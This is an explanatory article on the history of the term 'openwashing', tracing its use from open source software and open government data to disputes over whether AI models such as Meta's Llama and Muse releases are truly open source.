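# Openwashing: the word, its origins in open data, and its use against "open" AI

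## What openwashing means and who coined the word

Openwashing is the practice of presenting a product, dataset, institution or AI model as open when it doesn't meet the standard that "open" implies. Michelle Thorne, who then worked for the licensing organisation Creative Commons in Berlin, published the earliest known definition on her blog in March 2009. Critics have since used the word against software vendors, education companies, publishers and governments, and more recently against AI developers. The word is almost always an accusation, and judging one requires knowing what "open" means in that case. For software and data, written definitions exist.

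The model for the word is "greenwashing", which means making a product or company look better for the environment than it is, often, as Bentley University's *The Deceptive Practice of Openwashing with Open Access Data* explains, in wording that stays technically true. By January 2008 the complaint was familiar enough that a marketing executive and two University of Oregon professors started an index of misleading green advertisements, according to Baylor Business Review's *True green or pale imitation?*

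### What "open" requires of software and data

Copyright covers a program as soon as someone writes it. Anyone else who wants to copy, change or share it needs permission. A licence is the document in which the copyright holder gives that permission and sets its conditions. McGreal (2012), in *Are publishers "Openwashing" content?*, observed that many people put material online because they want others to use it, and so believe it is open, even though copyright applies by default and opening a work takes a special licence.

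Two standards define what such a licence must grant for software. The Free Software Foundation's Free Software Definition lists four freedoms. The Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published in 1998, lists ten criteria in plainer, more businesslike language. In May 2009, Tarus Balog, who ran a company around the network-monitoring program OpenNMS, compared the two definitions on his blog *Adventures in Open Source Software* to show that open source software is free software under another name.

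| Freedom in the Free Software Definition | Matching criteria in the Open Source Definition |
|---|---|
| Run the program for any purpose | 6: no restriction on fields of use, such as business or genetic research |
| Study the program and adapt it | 2: the program must include source code; 3: the licence must allow modification |
| Redistribute copies | 1: free redistribution |
| Release improved versions to the public | 3: the licence must allow modified versions to go out on the original terms |

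The OSI also reviews licences and approves those that comply, so a buyer can check the claim "this program is open source" by looking up its licence. But Riehle (2024) points out that the OSI's definition covers only the software itself, not how people develop it. A company can write every line in private, reject every outside contribution and still publish open source software.

Many people expect more of openness than the permissions in a licence. Chuang, Fan and colleagues (2022) say the idea suggests shared production, civic engagement, accountability and alternative forms of governance, among other things, but note that the word "participation" has no prominent place in the open software licences. Much of the disagreement over openwashing comes from this gap between what licences permit and the conduct people hope will accompany them.

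The Open Knowledge Foundation maintains the Open Definition, a standard for data and content. It too requires that anyone may use, modify and share the material for any purpose, which rules out non-commercial licences. Boswarva, a blogger on open data, argues that deliberate openwashing is usually easy to recognise in that field because the definition is widely adopted. Elsewhere it can be hard to spot because "open" means different things in different fields.

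### Thorne's two posts

In March 2009, Michelle Thorne wrote that to openwash is "to spin a product or company as open, although it is not". She was then coordinating the adaptation of Creative Commons licences in more than fifty jurisdictions. She also co-organised Open Everything Berlin, a monthly salon on open source strategies, according to transmediale's profile *Michelle Thorne*. Her wording also appears in *Openwashing* (Masson, 2014), an article by the OSI's general manager.

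Thorne's example was Berlin Partner, which markets the city and had adopted the slogan "be open. be free. be Berlin." while its terms of use contradicted the principles of openness. Someone who worked on licences would have noticed the mismatch, but it is less clear that the slogan was false. According to ANMT's *After "Be Berlin", it's time for "Wir.Berlin"*, the campaign ran from 2008 to 2020 and presented Berlin as an open metropolis and a symbol of freedom. Most people who saw the posters would have taken "open" to mean tolerant and welcoming. Thorne's charge works only if advertising its openness gives a city some duty about the reuse of its material.

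Thorne returned to the subject on 1 June 2009, in an account of a salon discussion. The participants had tried to name the conditions of openness, and most of their definitions included transparency, participation and access. Thorne contrasted these loose definitions with "free", which she tied to four fixed freedoms. She wrote that an "open" platform might let everyone in at no charge yet operate in a proprietary way and keep its users from governing themselves, and she gave Facebook's terms of service as an example. Without a strict definition, people could abuse the word "open" more easily.

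The new example was Coca-Cola's "Open Happiness" campaign, and it is weaker than the first. "Open" in that slogan is a verb, presumably referring to opening a bottle, and Coca-Cola claimed nothing about licences or governance. The campaign does illustrate Thorne's other worry, which was more about the word than about deceived customers. "Open is vogue", she wrote, and she predicted that companies would keep using the word until it no longer meant much.

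Thorne thought there was good reason to protest against openwashing, but she also questioned her own side, asking what legitimacy a small gathering in Berlin had to dictate a definition of openness to the world. The Free Software Foundation looked after the definition of free software, but "openness" had no such caretaker, and she left undecided whether an official one would help.

### An older complaint

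The term "open source" did have a caretaker, the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which had already run into trouble with companies abusing the term. In *Will The Real Open Source CRM Please Stand Up?*, the OSI's president answered people who wanted to know when it would confront those companies. The post traces the trouble to "around 2006" and calls that "last year", so it was written in 2007, two years before Thorne's definition.

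By the OSI president's account, policing the term "open source" was easy until 2006. Every two or three months the OSI would hear of a company that advertised software as open source under an unapproved licence. Someone, usually Russ Nelson, sent a polite letter, and most companies replied that they had not known and would promote the product in some other way. From 2006 some vendors replied instead that they had as much right as the OSI to define the term, or that their licences did satisfy the definition and the board was being obtuse. The president named three sellers of customer relationship management software, SugarCRM, SplendidCRM and Centric, and stated in capital letters that their licences were not open source licences. The president proposed that vendors, press and analysts agree to keep the term for software under OSI-approved licences, and cited Microsoft, which called its own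 restricted programme "Shared Source", as an example of honest labelling.

Such an appeal depended on goodwill. Balog wrote in 2009 that part of him wished the OSI had obtained a trademark on "open source", which would have given it something to enforce. The list of approved licences was also disputed. One contested family of licences was called "badgeware" because they required people who reused a program to keep displaying the vendor's branding. The OSI later approved a licence that grew out of that argument, the Common Public Attribution License. In *Greetings, Earthlings! Need quotes for article*, Fontana (2011), writing from Red Hat, still placed it at the outer limit of what he would accept.

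The wider complaint, about conduct as well as licences, is also older than the word "openwashing". *The Foundations of Openness* began as a paper at Oxford in March 2007, prompted by companies with "pseudo" open source projects that were often not open at all. It proposed judging openness on five themes: source, standards, knowledge, governance and market.

### "Fauxpen" and the rival credits

Phil Marsosudiro came up with a near-synonym, "fauxpen source", on 2 May 2009, two months after Thorne's first post. He was at a dinner party in North Carolina, listening to his host, Balog, talk about open source. Balog's post on the phrase is dated 7 May in his archive. A website soon defined the term as software that is claimed to be open source but lacks the full freedoms of the Open Source Definition.

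Balog himself used the word to criticise companies that put some of their code under an approved licence, market themselves as open source and earn their money from commercial licences for the rest. He argued that Google and Microsoft release millions of lines of code, yet neither calls itself an open source company. His accusation differs from the OSI's, because such a company may label each of its licences correctly.

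Others used "fauxpen" more broadly. Searls, in *Open vs. Fauxpen*, relayed the blogger Tristan Louis's definition, which covered any platform that its provider calls open but tightly controls. The examples were Second Life, Facebook, Twitter and the iPhone. By December, Techrights (2009) had published a complaint about projects that meet the bare minimum for the name "open source" but add trademark conditions or refuse community contributions. "Fauxpen" never caught on as widely as "openwashing", though FOSS Force has used it in recent years for licences that make source code available but restrict its use.

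Balog had found earlier uses of "fauxpen source" through Google and did not claim that his friend Marsosudiro was the first to use it. He compared the case to Leibniz and Newton, who developed calculus independently. That August, in *Doc Searls on "Fauxpen" Source* (2009), he repeated that Marsosudiro had come up with the term independently and might not have been the first.

The same caution applies to who coined "openwashing". Masson credited Thorne with the first definition, but only "as far as I know". At a conference in October 2011, the education writer Anya Kamenetz spoke of "David Wiley's concept of 'openwashing'" but gave no date for Wiley's use. Downes (2011) repeated the attribution in *DIY U at Educause*. Christian Villum is also mentioned because his post *Openwashing* applied the word to data that is available without being open. FORRT's glossary entry *Open washing* lists Villum's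 post among its references and omits Thorne's, but does not credit Villum with coining the word. Brandusescu (2016), in *Openwashing, anyone?*, described the order more carefully, writing that Thorne identified the concept and Villum added to it.

Thorne's definition is the earliest known, and its date is recorded. Nobody has shown that she was the first to use the word, and it would be hard to show, because anyone who knows "greenwashing" could come up with it independently. In October 2025, Matt Mullenweg, a co-founder of WordPress, described in *Greenwashing* (2025) what he saw as an open source form of greenwashing and added, "perhaps call it openwashing".

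### The charge in software marketing

The word reached the software trade in early 2011 through Klint Finley, a journalist at ReadWriteWeb. bergie.iki.fi's *Openwashing* reproduces a passage in which Finley starts from the premise that the contest between open and proprietary was over and that "open won". Almost every vendor now wanted the label, and those without an open source product talked about open standards or an open API, the interface through which other programs connect to a service. The main question for buyers was now which products were open, rather than whether open or proprietary products were better.

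Finley's main example shows how far the charge had moved beyond false labelling, since NASA's complaint was about control. NASA was using cloud software from Eucalyptus Systems and doubted that it could grow to meet the agency's needs. Its engineers wrote code to fix this, but Eucalyptus rejected the code because it conflicted with features of a closed version that the company sold. In extracts published in P2P Foundation's *How to avoid openwashing?*, Finley conceded that Eucalyptus had misled nobody, because the source code was available and the company was upfront about its proprietary product. He concluded that openness works better as a scale than as a yes-or-no property. He advised buyers to check the licence, the community and governance, the terms of service for APIs, and any "open core" arrangement, in which the basic program is open source and customers pay for closed additions.

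Michael Coté of the analyst firm RedMonk, one of Finley's sources, published his full answers in RedMonk's *Openwashing*. He put ignorance first among the causes, because going open source takes more legal thinking than many companies expect, and mistakes in the fine print invite criticism. He put profit second, but unlike people such as Balog, he counted open core as openwashing only when companies sold "cripple-ware", in which the open part is too weak to be useful alone. He also described companies that open a project but let only their own staff work on it, or keep its plans secret, as he thought Google did with Android. Others had opened their code in good faith, then changed the licence after a competitor made money from it. If Coté was right about ignorance, many cases lack the intent to deceive that "washing" suggests.

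Competitors had their own reasons to make the charge. VMware made virtualisation software, which lets one physical computer run as several. It had spent years acquiring open source businesses, which The Register's *VMware whitewashes self in open source* (2011) attributed to a wish to win over developers. In March 2012 Scott Crenshaw, head of the cloud unit at Red Hat, told a round table in London that VMware had been "joining a lot of consortiums with the word 'open' in the title" while its architecture locked customers in. He said VMware could claim to be open once it open-sourced its core virtualisation product. He also accused Microsoft of using one part of its cloud to draw customers into the rest.

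ITBusiness.ca's *Beware of cloud 'open-washing' says Red Hat* used the word in its headline, but none of Crenshaw's quoted remarks contain it. TechCentral.ie's *VMware and Microsoft clouds not open* (2012) ran the same story without the word. Red Hat, which had reported annual revenue of $1.13 billion that week, sold rival products, so it was hardly a neutral judge. It was also applying its own test, set out that February in *The Open Cloud*, which described a range of attributes, including the freedom to move an application between clouds without rewriting it, and said that customers got the full benefit only from the full set.

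Crenshaw was right that VMware's core product was closed, but "open cloud" had no agreed definition that VMware could have violated. The Linux Foundation's *Defining the Open Cloud* describes an industry panel where Sam Ramji of the API company Apigee argued that a cloud could be open without published source code, as long as its APIs were open and customers could get their data out. The other panellists disagreed.

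People also disagreed about how much harm openwashing did. Social Media Today's *OpenWashing doesn't really work* argued that open source resists deception, so false claims soon become obvious and backfire on the company. That may be true among developers, who can read a licence. Masson was concerned with purchasing departments, which knew how to buy proprietary software but had to make sense of phrases like "based on open source" and "supports open source". He saw openwashing as a result of open source's success, since companies had come to benefit from using the label just as many newcomers arrived who could not check it.

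### Watters's definition

The best-known definition after Thorne's came from education technology. In 2012 Blackboard, which sold proprietary software for running courses, bought Moodlerooms and NetSpot, two companies that supported schools using the open source alternative, Moodle. Blackboard called this "no mere dalliance with open source". Audrey Watters, who wrote about the industry on her site Hack Education, responded in a tweet, defining openwashing as putting on "an appearance of open-source and open-licensing" to market a business that remains proprietary in practice.

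Thorne's definition depends on whether the thing on offer is open. Under Watters's definition, a company can own a real open source business and still be openwashing if it uses that business to improve the image of a proprietary one. Moodle's licence did not change when Blackboard bought the two firms.

Watters also gave simpler examples in *From Open to Justice* (2014), a talk to open access advocates. She listed the Open Education Alliance, the language-teaching company Open English, and OpenClass, a course platform from the textbook publisher Pearson, and said she did not know what "open" referred to in any of these names. Kamenetz had been more forgiving of OpenClass in 2011. It was free to use, and she thought it rational for a large company to try several strategies at once, but she thought Moodle was a better choice for a college that wanted to be truly open.

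By 2014 Watters had stopped believing that a stricter definition would settle such arguments. Her reason was inBloom, a project with $100 million in funding that built a shared store of American pupils' records on code meant to be open source. Its specification covered hundreds of items about each child, including disability type, disciplinary action and eligibility for free school meals. Parents organised against it, the participating states and districts withdrew, and in April 2014 inBloom announced that it would close. Watters argued that open code could free a school from a proprietary database but would not change the duty to collect the data or who would use it. A project could meet every licensing demand of open source advocates and still leave pupils worse off, and she wanted critics to argue about that directly as a political issue.

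## How the charge was used against open data and open government

inBloom showed Watters that a project could follow the rules on licensing and still do harm. Open government had a similar problem, because the phrase had come to mean two things. Harlan Yu and David Robinson (2013), in *The New Ambiguity of Open Government*, traced it to the 1950s and the debates that led to the US Freedom of Information Act, when it referred to politically sensitive disclosures. Recent policies had stretched it to cover any public body that shared data over the internet. "Open government data" could therefore mean data that makes a government more accountable, or neutral data that is easy to reuse. A city that publishes its bus timetables for app developers has released open government data, even if it keeps every contract secret.

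Critics used "openwashing" for two failings. One is a false label, where a publisher calls data open even though it doesn't meet the definition. The other is selective disclosure, where the published data meets the definition but the publisher withholds the revealing data. Anyone can check for a false label by reading the licence and trying to download the file. Selective disclosure is harder to prove because the critic has to know what is missing and why.

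### False labels

Christian Villum, who worked for the Open Knowledge Foundation, wrote his 2014 post in reply to an article in the Danish magazine Computerworld. The magazine had reported the consultancy Accenture's view that a company's data should flow freely through the organisation and perhaps beyond it, and gave Google Maps as an example. Villum objected that Google supplied an image of its map data but kept the underlying data. Users could not download the data, change it or run it from their own servers.

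He set a legal and a technical condition for open data. The licence must allow free reuse, requiring at most credit and the same licence on derived works. The data must also be available in bulk and in machine-readable formats. Google Maps failed this test, and he offered OpenStreetMap as the fully open alternative. More than 800,000 apps and businesses used Google's maps, and all of them depended on Google to keep supplying the data, whereas a business that builds on OpenStreetMap can keep its own copy.

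Villum expected readers to ask why a company would pay to collect data and then give it away. He answered with the example of OpenCorporates, a British firm that published company-register data under an open licence. Publishing the data made the firm a natural choice for paid analysis and advice. Competitors could also use the data if they shared what they made from it on the same terms.

Villum's distinction between available and open data is sound, but Google Maps is an awkward example of openwashing. He defined the practice as publishers claiming their data is open when it is merely available under limiting terms. Here the praise came from a magazine, and he quoted no such claim by Google.

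Owen Boswarva's 2018 collection of cases is better evidence, because most of the publishers had chosen the word "open" themselves.

| Publisher and label | What users actually got |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, "Microsoft Research Open Data" | For most datasets, non-commercial use for a limited time, with no right to modify or redistribute |
| DigitalGlobe, "Open Data Program" | Free satellite images after natural disasters, for non-commercial use only |
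| Bloomberg, "Open Data and Linked Data Platform" | A delivery system for proprietary datasets, for Bloomberg's data clients |
| Canal & River Trust, "open" map data | Data under two licences, neither of them open |
| Open University, "linked open data" on listening to music | A Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use |

Microsoft's case is the clearest. Its licence for some of its datasets barred everyone else from commercial use but let Microsoft exploit derivative works commercially. The rest of its repository was harder to judge because it carried a new Linux Foundation licence that was meant for open data but was not on the list of licences conforming to the Open Definition. Boswarva also had doubts about the Linux Foundation licence's privacy clauses.

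He called DigitalGlobe's aims laudable. The company had released images of the damage from Hurricane Michael in Florida, which relief workers could use for free. But publicly funded satellite programmes such as Landsat and Copernicus had already made open imagery familiar. DigitalGlobe's label was false because it used "open" for something narrower than what those programmes offered.

Users of the Canal & River Trust's data had lost rights. Until 2012, when the trust took over from the state-owned British Waterways, anyone could get older versions of several of these datasets under the Open Government Licence. Bloomberg's case is different, as is the "Open Data Initiative" that Microsoft announced with Adobe and SAP to help clients move their own data between systems. In both, "open" seems to mean only that computers can exchange the data easily. A buyer who understood the product would lose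 nothing, but the name still drew on the reputation of open data.

A much larger survey shows how rarely governments met the definition. The third edition of the Web Foundation's *Open Data Barometer* (2016) covered 1,380 government datasets in 92 countries. Its *Global Report* found that 76% were online in some form but barely 10% were fully open. Fewer than 18% had an open licence. About half were machine-readable, and only half of those could be downloaded in bulk. The European Data Portal's *Fourth Edition of the Open Data Barometer launched* (2017) reported that the next edition, which covered 115 countries, found fewer than one in ten datasets fully open.

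These figures do not measure openwashing, because the researchers did not count how often anyone called a closed dataset open.

### Selective disclosure

Two commenters on Villum's post thought the word should cover more than bad licences, including some data that could pass his test. One described companies and governments that put no restrictions on certain datasets but used them as "figleaves" to distract from inequality and the unchecked exercise of power, while rarely releasing data about those problems. The same commenter had attended the Open Government Partnership's summit and was stunned at how little attention people there paid to governments that promoted open data while restricting free expression. The other commenter wanted to include "vacuous" data, which is outdated, incorrect or of no interest to anyone.

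Jonathan Gray of Open Knowledge made a similar point in his 2015 *Interview for The Guardian on Why Open Data Doesn't Mean Open Government*. He said that open data removes legal and technical barriers to using information but cannot replace access-to-information laws, whistleblower protections or a free press. He thought some governments might see open data as an easy way to look democratic.

The Open Data Barometer listed "open-washing" among its key findings, but used the word for both complaints. Its summary accused many governments of advertising open data policies to appear more democratic. Later, the report defined open washing as calling data open when it "does not truly meet the full open criteria", which describes a false label. Yet the causes it gave were weak privacy laws, weak freedom of information laws and the lack of a right to data. The lack of a freedom of information law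 undermines a government's claim to be open, but the government can still put a proper open licence on a dataset.

That October, Ana Brandusescu, a researcher at the Web Foundation, moderated a session on openwashing in Madrid, ahead of the International Open Data Conference. Her account gives the clearest example of selective disclosure, in which a government publishes information about its contracts, but in too little detail for the public to learn who bid, how the winner was chosen or how the money was spent. It may also leave out the subcontractors who run the projects. Brandusescu reported that participants wanted governments to publish politically sensitive data, such as spending and contracts, and not just weather data and other safe material that makes it easy to "tick 'open data boxes'". They also criticised governments that set up a portal with little in it and ran a hackathon.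 The group did not agree on a definition of openwashing.

The Barometer figures give this complaint some support, because three kinds of data useful for investigating corruption were rarely open. Only the United Kingdom and Brazil published individual spending transactions as open data, and only Australia had an open company register. Contract data was online in 82% of the countries but fully open in 8%. But openness did not closely follow political sensitivity. Budgets, which the Madrid group counted as sensitive, were the most open of the fifteen kinds of data, at 18%. Legislation was online almost everywhere, yet only 4% of countries published it as open data. Much of the closed data probably stays closed because of cost and neglect.

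Boswarva also suggested that the charge might apply to a whole policy, when a government commits itself to data that is "open by default" and then excludes much of the country's most important information. This charge is easier to assess than a general complaint about secrecy, because one can compare what the government promised with what it released. Critics have since made a related complaint about AI developers who publish a model but withhold its training data.

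The complaint persisted as portals grew. The journalism network GIJN quoted the Barometer's 2017 finding that government portals "often do not contain the data people really want and need". *Open data meets data justice* (Santoro, Chandrasekhar and Milan, 2026) argued that data can meet every technical and legal requirement and still give the public only a selective view of government. It cited Schwoerer's 2022 research suggesting that much of the data on New York City's portal may not address the issues residents care about most.

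They also described reports from early in the second Trump administration that US agencies had altered, suppressed or removed open datasets, particularly on health and the environment. Some of the datasets contained words such as "diverse", "LGBTQ" or "women". Researchers and advocacy groups rushed to archive what they could. Removing data is openwashing only if the government still claims to be open about the subject. But the episode shows a limit of the definition, under which people may copy data that a government has released, but the government need not keep releasing it.

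### Decoupling in New York, London and Berlin

In *Openwashing*, Maximilian Heimstädt (2017) tried to explain how such gaps arise inside organisations. The public increasingly expects organisations to share internal information that the organisations prefer to control. He studied how open data initiatives in New York, London and Berlin dealt with that tension. He used interviews, observation and document analysis, according to van Maanen (2023) in *Studying open government data*.

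Heimstädt's central idea is "decoupling", a term from institutional theory for appearing to satisfy an outside expectation while keeping internal practice separate from it. For instance, a city might adopt an open data policy and launch a portal while its departments go on deciding what outsiders may see much as they did before. Bentley University's library, summarizing the study, quotes his explanation that staff resist because control over information gives them informal power, which they lose when they have to share that information. Departments can therefore resist openness even when the mayor sincerely supports it.

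Heimstädt used the three cities to derive three forms of decoupling, which he called selecting, bending and orchestrating. The following cases from elsewhere help illustrate them, though none proves an intent to conceal.

Selecting means excluding part of the data or part of the audience. An office would be selecting if it held the bidders' names but left them out of the contract records that people discussed in Madrid. Bending means releasing information while keeping some control over what it represents. The Barometer researchers found, for example, that governments often published trade data only as aggregates, which made it less useful. Orchestrating means creating new information for a particular audience. Crime data may be an example, since governments most often published it as thematic reports, whose writers can choose what to emphasize.

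Heimstädt built these categories from case studies of three large, wealthy cities. He did not measure how often each form occurs, and we cannot infer from these cities how common the practice is among governments in general. The categories are useful for working out what might have happened to a dataset before its release, but a match needs further investigation.

Later research on public bodies has found similar behaviour and more ordinary reasons for it. In *The politics of open government data*, Erna Ruijer and colleagues treated data as a strategic resource that organisations are unlikely to share freely, and described responses ranging from conformity to active resistance. Anderson (2025) found in *Transparency or Apparent Transparency in Dutch Municipalities* that whenever municipalities decided to disclose all their communication, officials emphasised certain information and did more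 of their consulting orally. Because conversations leave no document to publish, even a complete archive could mislead council members.

Feeney, Fusi and Pezo, in *Which data should be publicly accessible*, noted that public managers increasingly support open data but still choose carefully what to release, partly because they worry about personal information and cyber incidents. The library at Bentley also accepts that sensitive data may be withheld, and adds that a simplified presentation may spare the public confusion. All publishers choose what to release, so a critic who alleges selective disclosure has to show more than that something is missing. The critic must also show that the publisher claimed to be more open than it was or had poor reasons for withholding the data.

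### Does openwashing require intent?

Coté had put ignorance first among the causes of openwashing in software. Villum's definition can also cover publishers who wrongly claim that data is open without knowing better. Boswarva thought many errors in single datasets might be innocent. Publishers may believe that every Creative Commons licence is open, or that a free download is enough to make data open. The Barometer researchers likewise attributed many failed attempts at open data to a lack of expertise, resources and support.

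Boswarva was less forgiving of Open Banking Limited, which the British banking industry had set up to comply with reforms ordered by the competition regulator. In 2017 it issued an "Open Data Licence" for information such as the location of cash machines, and he considered neither the licence nor the data open. He doubted that this was a mistake, because the Open Data Institute had advised on the planning. A publisher's response to criticism is also evidence of whether a false label is a mistake. Most of the software companies that received a polite letter from the Open Source Initiative before 2006 stopped using the term "open source", and a publisher that keeps a false label after such a warning can no longer claim not to know.

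At the 2018 International Open Data Conference, a session framed around Heimstädt's study discussed cases where the publisher could not release the data at all. In *Open Washing* (2018), James McKinney, Oscar Montiel and Ana Brandusescu described one that participants had raised. A charity with an open data policy uses a donor's money to hire a local researcher. When someone asks for the data, the charity refers them to the donor because of the intellectual property terms in the funding agreement. The donor refers them to the researcher, who wants to publish an article first, so the data is not released despite the charity's policy.

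Participants concluded that such a situation becomes open washing when a government fails, "whether deliberately or through negligence", to secure the rights to publish valuable data. Under that standard, governments are responsible for the contracts they sign and the services they sell, as well as the files they already own.

Canada's postal codes are hard to judge by this standard. They are the country's most requested dataset, but they belong to Canada Post, a state-owned enterprise that the government's Directive on Open Government does not cover. Officials who follow the directive cannot release them, and Canada Post breaks no rule by withholding them. If anyone is openwashing, it is the government, which decides how far the directive reaches, and even then the charge depends on what the government claims. A directive that plainly excludes state-owned enterprises may be too narrow without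 being deceptive. If ministers say it opens up the whole state, the missing postal codes are evidence of openwashing.

The British government controlled the Royal Mail's postcode data until it privatised the company, and it could have kept the data public as part of the sale but did not. "Negligence" is therefore a fairer charge against it than against Canadian officials, who were working under a directive they did not write.

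The session also distinguished people who publish data from those who misrepresent it. McKinney and colleagues wrote that well-meaning public servants with limited resources are not open washing, but that others may "wash" their efforts. A minister might oversell a modest release to claim success after a lot of work. An international ranking might reward the release despite its faults, and governments can study the Barometer's scoring method to get a better mark. In these cases the dataset may be labeled accurately, and the misleading claim comes from someone else.

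Participants in the Spanish-speaking group described another problem with such boasting. Where a governing party branded its work as "open", civil servants tended to see openness as political work on top of their normal duties, and the next government had a reason to undo it. The English-speaking group proposed that governments routinely state why they have not released a dataset. That would make it harder to withhold data quietly, and it would let officials say when they lack the rights or the money to release it.

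## How the charge moved to AI

A critic can usually tell whether data or software is falsely labelled "open" by checking the licence and the files it covers. An AI model has more parts. Its developer can publish some and withhold others, and two people who call the same model "open" may be thinking of different parts.

### The parts of an AI system

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model on a powerful enough computer. Developers produce the weights by running training code over a very large collection of text, images or other data. Documentation describes how they did it, and a licence covers whatever they release.

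The Open Source Definition requires source code so that people can adapt a program, but source code has no obvious equivalent for a model. People can fine-tune a model, which means training its weights further on their own examples, without the original training data, but they need that data to rebuild the model or check what went into it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether training data counts as part of a model's source. One of its examples is R1, whose Chinese developer, DeepSeek, released the weights and the training methods but not the data.

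In *Open (For Business)*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) compared Meta's Llama 2 with GPT-Neo, from the nonprofit EleutherAI. People had described both language models as open. Meta's later Llama 4 differs from GPT-Neo in much the same way as Llama 2 does, judging by its entry in the European Open Source AI Index, which assesses models part by part.

| Part | Llama 4 | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Available to download | Available to download |
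| Code | The model's architecture and examples of how to run it | Released, with the model's configuration |
| Training data | A general description | The Pile, a public collection built from 22 smaller datasets |
| Documentation | A model card, but no datasheet about the data and no research paper | Detailed information about training |
| Licence | Meta's own, with limits on users and uses | The MIT licence, which the OSI approves |

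Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* quotes Meta's statement that it trained its Llama 4 Scout model on about 40 trillion tokens, the small units that developers divide data into. The data came from public and licensed sources and from Meta's own products, including public Instagram posts and people's interactions with its chatbot. Outsiders can see what kinds of material Meta used, but they can't look up whether it included a particular book.

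In their 2024 survey of generative AI systems, Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse also judged each system part by part. They found that many supposedly open systems were open-weight at best, because developers withheld information about training data.

### Testing the Llama licences

The argument over Llama began in July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2 and called it "the next generation of our open source LLM" (large language model). In the announcement, Mark Zuckerberg praised open source for letting many more developers build with new technology (Fortune, 2023). The Register column *Metas Llama 2 is not open source* (2023) accused the company of "open source washing" and quoted the investor Erica Brescia, who asked how Meta and its partner Microsoft could justify the term when the licence lacked OSI approval and did not comply with the Open Source Definition.

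Two days after the launch, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) objected in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*. It asked Meta to correct its claim and accused the company of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". The OSI left open whether a language model could properly be called open source at all. It could still object because the licence broke two criteria that apply whichever parts of a model count as source. Criterion 5 forbids discrimination against persons or groups, and criterion 6 forbids restrictions on fields of use.

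A later version, Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), shows how the two criteria apply. It grants free, worldwide permission to use, copy, modify and distribute the model, except to any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release. Such a company has to ask Meta for permission, which Meta may refuse "in its sole discretion". Few companies are that large, and a start-up that passed the threshold after the release date would keep its rights. The clause still fails criterion 5, which makes no exception for small groups.

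The licence also makes Meta's list of banned uses part of the agreement. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) bans uses that include military and nuclear applications, regulated drugs, and the operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies or heavy machinery. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electric company that wants Llama's help in managing a city's grid. The policy forbids this, but the company may use Llama for work unrelated to running the grid. Criterion 6 does not allow a licence to restrict uses in this way.

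The OSI defended criterion 6 by arguing that nobody can know in advance which uses will turn out well. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used open source operating system, became popular in medical devices, airplanes and rockets because its licence didn't limit what people could do with it. A ban on work with controlled substances might block something beneficial. The OSI also objected to a rule that users must obey the law, since laws conflict between countries and can be unjust. Readers who worry about the misuse of AI may well prefer Meta's position. The OSI said it questioned only Meta's use of the term "open source" for Llama, not its wish to limit Llama for competitive purposes.

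Meta's FAQ doesn't give a yes or no answer to its own question, "Are Llama models open source?" Instead, Meta says it uses a "bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with protections against misuse. Preventing misuse is a reason for the list of banned uses, but it doesn't explain the 700-million-user threshold, which depends on a company's size and not on what it does with the model. Meta was more candid in the licence than in its marketing, since the licence refers to "Meta's proprietary Llama 3.2".

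Meta did relax one rule with Llama 3.1. The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 had barred people from using the models' output to train other AI models. Licences from Llama 3.1 onwards allow this, but anyone who distributes the resulting model must begin its name with "Llama". Products built on Llama must also display "Built with Llama", a requirement much like the "badgeware" terms that had divided open source advocates in the 2000s.

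### Who is excluded in Europe

The Open Source Initiative returned to the subject in February 2025 with *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, this time using the phrase "open washing". It endorsed the Free Software Foundation's finding that the Llama 3.1 licence denied users the freedom to use the model for any purpose. It added that newer versions had gone further by excluding "any persons in the European Union from using the model without explanation".

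That overstates the exclusion. According to Meta's FAQ, the clause appears in the use policies for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 and applies only to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. It seems to have had no practical effect on Llama 3.3. Meta's team replied to a question about the clause in ptrdvn's thread *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, by saying that the 70-billion-parameter model was text-only. Llama 4 is different because Meta trained both Scout and the larger Maverick on multimodal data.

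The clause withholds the licence from individuals who live in the EU and companies based there, but not from people who use a finished product. A start-up in Berlin therefore may not build an app on Llama 4, while a Californian competitor may build one and sell it to customers in Berlin. The clause discriminates against persons more plainly than the user threshold does, since it depends on where someone lives or has a head office. The policy does not explain the exclusion, but Meta had said in 2024 that it would keep future multimodal models out of the EU to avoid penalties under privacy law.

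### Meta's newer labels

Meta now releases models on different terms. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model and offered other companies only a private preview. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made the model more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. In August Meta published the much smaller Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard OSI-approved licence (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*). In October it released the weights of a large model, Muse Spark Open.

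Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) calls the model "open-weight" and uses "open-source" only for an unrelated app on which Meta had tested it. "Open-weight" is the accurate term, because the new licence has limits similar to Llama's. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reported that a company selling the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. Products must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and Meta forbids military and critical infrastructure uses.

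Such a licence would fail criteria 5 and 6, as Llama's did. But "open-weight" means only that people can download the weights, which they can. A critic could still object to the word "Open" in the product's name, though the description beside it makes deception less likely. Meta's executives have been less careful with their wording. On the day of the release, its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said that "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models", using "open-source" to mean any release of weights.

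### Models that are open throughout

Some developers publish nearly everything. Smith and colleagues cite the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that has released what they call powerful, fully open source models, along with the tools for evaluating them. They also cite Boltz-1, a biology model that a group at MIT released with its training data. Outside researchers who find an odd behaviour in such a model can look for its cause in the data, whereas with Llama they can study the behaviour but only guess at the data behind it.

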